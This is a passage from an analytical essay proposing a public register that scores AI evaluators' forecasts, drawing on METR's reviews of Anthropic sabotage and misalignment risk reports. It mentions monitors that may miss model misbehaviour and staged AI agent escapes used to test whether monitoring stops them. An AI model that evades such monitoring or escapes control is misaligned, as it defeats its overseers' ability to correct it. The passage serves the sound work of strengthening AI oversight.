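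Paying evaluators from a central pool is harder because someone has to fund it. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on new ways to pay auditors, along with compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. No published trial appears to have tested any of these on AI evaluators.

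Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. METR (2026) was not paid for its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic chose to let METR in, supplied most of the evidence, and could edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final text. Adan and colleagues, in their study of who can evaluate independently, ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, publish without restriction, continue from one model to the next, and attack a model without risking its access. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, money and model access behind them were at most partly independent.

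That makes assignment more important than pay. Gujarat had enough auditors to spread across hundreds of plants, whereas only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on evaluating frontier AI. Still, choosing at random among three qualified groups would stop the developer from picking the most lenient one. It would also make records easier to compare, because no evaluator could build a good record by taking only easy models.

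### A record of every examination

Suppose an independent body kept a register, and evaluators had to lodge an entry there before a model came out. An entry for a shopping agent, due for release on 12 March, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date lodged | 3 March |
| Model | Version 4.2; the developer is keeping an exact copy |
| Fault | The agent pays refunds to people who aren't entitled to them |
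| Severity and probability | Losses above $10,000 by 12 September: 30%. Losses above $1 million: 2% |
| Access | Five working days; prompts and answers only |
| Choice and pay | The register drew the evaluator at random and paid a fixed fee |
| Who decides | A named accountant reads the refund logs after 12 September; if the logs are incomplete, the result is "unresolved" |
| Publication | The full entry appears by 12 October, whatever happened |

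The date of a judgment matters because evaluators learn from what happens after a release. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which no incident had come to light. It was sensible to use that evidence, but a judgment is easier to make after those weeks than before them, so a fair record would score the two kinds separately.

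Naming the fault and its severity prevents arguments about whether a later problem counts. The two levels of loss also let the register use the weighted scores described earlier.

The probability has to be a number. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that people may take "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, so an evaluator who writes "might" can hardly be wrong. Tetlock and colleagues also note that when an event doesn't occur, forecasters commonly make the excuse that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A deadline and a named judge prevent most of these excuses.

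METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5.1 is a good example of how to fill in the access field. It lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Readers can tell from this that METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and ran only a few tests itself. If Mythos 5.1 later showed a serious ability that nobody had reported, readers could judge fairly how much METR was to blame.

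Publishing every entry gives clean results the same prominence as warnings. The register could also include a short note on each suspicion the evaluator investigated and dropped, since the audit experiments suggest that people get little credit for such work unless others see it.

### METR's careful verdict

METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how difficult much of this would be. The report, published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher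 risk.

METR's judgement that the risk was low is hard to score. If no catastrophe happens, METR was right, but so was everyone else who expected none, including people who had read nothing. If one does happen, METR can fairly answer that a low risk isn't zero and that it had criticised the evidence. That answer wouldn't be evasive, because the reviewers seem to have said what they believed, which was complicated.

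The wording of Anthropic's report adds to the difficulty. Its contents list grades claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely", and describes some harms as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had rated the misalignment risk as "very low" in its previous report. Suppose "very low" means a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in each six-month period, and "low" means one in 100. The register would need about 255 periods in a row without a catastrophe, or more than 120 years, before the evidence favoured "very low" over "low" by ten to one.

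Parts of the verdict are much easier to check. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic could test this by planting misbehaviour in its own systems and counting how often its monitoring detected it. Other experts could read the same internal report, without seeing METR's review, and judge whether the argument was adequate. If the reviewers had given a numerical estimate for each of these points, the register could have scored those estimates within a few months.

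METR's earlier review of another part of Anthropic's work shows why the argument and the conclusion need separate entries. In February Anthropic argued in a report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey behind this claim was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A record of the agreement alone would leave out the flaws METR found in Anthropic's argument, which were the most useful part of the review.

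METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when the company was calling the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Readers can learn a lot about Anthropic from these reviews, but little about how often METR is right. The reviews would make a good start for a register if each contained half a dozen checkable forecasts.

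### Assurance levels and flaw reports

None of the main proposals for improving AI evaluation is quite a record of this kind, though several would help to build one.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves, given what the auditors saw and how much they took on trust. Level 1 is about the best that anyone does now, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

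A level describes an audit before its outcome is known, so two evaluators could both carry out level 2 audits and miss faults at very different rates. A register would reveal the difference, and the levels would make the comparison fairer by showing which evaluators did similar work. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would settle many arguments over whether an evaluator missed a fault or the developer introduced it later.

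They also call for published assessments of auditors' quality, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise the firms that audit American companies. A similar body could keep the register and, unlike a voluntary scheme, would have the authority to demand every report. That authority matters because evaluators with poor results are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

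Flaw reports come from a different tradition, in which outsiders who come across a security problem tell the company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that they were largely incompatible. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and nine allowed public disclosure. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the person had used it. Developers said they needed to know the version and the product to fix problems.

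After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required questions. It produces a report that software can read, and it can send that report to several companies and databases at once. This would make catches much easier to count, and companies that received the same report on the same day would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told them. But a tester who examines a model carefully and finds nothing has no flaw to report, so a record made only from flaw reports would include catches and false alarms but no correct clean results. It would also make people who report everything look better than they should.

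### Gaming the register

Once jobs depend on a score, people will look for easy ways to improve it. An evaluator with a poor Brier score of 0.25 on ten difficult questions could add 90 trivial ones, such as whether the agent will start answering in Latin, and give each a 1% chance. If none of them happens, the average falls to 0.025. The register can prevent this by asking every evaluator of a model the same questions, and by comparing the score on each answer with the score for forecasting the base rate.

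Evaluators could also copy one another. If everyone submits a sealed answer by the same deadline, they can't see each other's answers, though they can still talk. Developers could cheat too, by fixing only the faults on the list, so some of the questions should stay sealed until after the release.

Evaluators would also pay most attention to whatever the register can score. They would work more on clear, countable faults that show up quickly and less on vague worries about what a model might do next year. The register should leave room for unscored opinions, and people choosing an evaluator should read them.

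### Keeping secrets and keeping score

Companies will object that they can't publish the details. METR dealt with Anthropic's redactions to its November assessment by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes these terms.

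Secrecy hinders scoring forecasts less than it hinders judging arguments, because the register needs only the forecast and the result. An evaluator can even keep a forecast secret for a while by publishing its hash before the release and the text afterwards. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing a single word would change the code, so anyone can check that the two match. The register must require evaluators to eventually publish every forecast they hash. Otherwise someone could hash ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

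This works badly when the result is secret too. If a model misbehaves inside the company and nobody outside hears of it, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Somebody with access to the company's incident records would have to decide such cases, and the public would have to trust that person.

Results can also arrive very late. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating of one chemical and biological risk after discovering a gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that it had missed for 11 months. Any evaluator who had declared those safeguards sound during that time would have been recorded as correct until the disclosure showed that they had missed the gap. So the register needs a way to reopen old entries.

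### Too few cases, and evaluators with none

Serious faults are rare, and planted faults can supply only some of the cases needed to judge an evaluator. Asking the evaluator many smaller questions about each model supplies more. An evaluator who answers 20 questions about each of ten models in a year will have 200 scored answers, about the number of questions in the IARPA tournament.

Answers about one model, like prompts written from one template, tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, which is still a far better basis for judging someone than one famous case. But the answers mostly measure skill on minor faults, and the existential-risk tournament is a reason not to assume that such skill extends to catastrophes.

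Newcomers complain that if companies hire only people with long records, nobody new can get one. But taking short records at face value would be unfair to everyone else, because a newcomer can easily be lucky five times. Statisticians often handle this by mixing each person's record with the average for the field. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.10 and the register adds 20 imaginary average cases to everyone's record. A newcomer who scored 0.02 on five cases would have an adjusted score of 0.084. A veteran who scored 0.06 on 100 cases would have 0.067 and still rank ahead. The number 20 is arbitrary here, but the register could choose it by checking how well evaluators' early scores predict their later ones.

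Random assignment would also help newcomers if the draw included a few of them, because they would get work that no cautious company would offer them. They would still need computers and access to the models. In the international tests that Adan and colleagues studied, Kenya's institute could contribute good test questions for years without gaining a record of running evaluations.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

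Under a simple register, an evaluator loses points for a warning that led the company to repair the model in time. An evaluator can partly avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for the model as it stands and one for the model after the proposed repair. Only the probability for the version released is then scored, so the evaluator still gets no credit for being right about the other version.

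For small faults, a company could choose at random which warnings to act on first. Suppose an evaluator gives 40 such warnings. The company picks ten at random, waits a month to see whether they prove real before making repairs, and acts on the other 30 immediately. If six of the ten do, the best estimate is that 60% of all 40 were real, though the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the company tested 100 warnings this way and 60 proved real, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%.

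No responsible company would do this with a fault that could hurt people. For such faults, the evaluator can record a second forecast about something the company can check immediately. If OpenAI's two worried employees had used a forecast register, they might have predicted that someone would stop the test in fewer than half of any staged escapes by AI agents. The company could have staged 20 escapes, counted the responses and repaired the monitoring within weeks. The employees would then have received credit even if no agent ever escaped for real.
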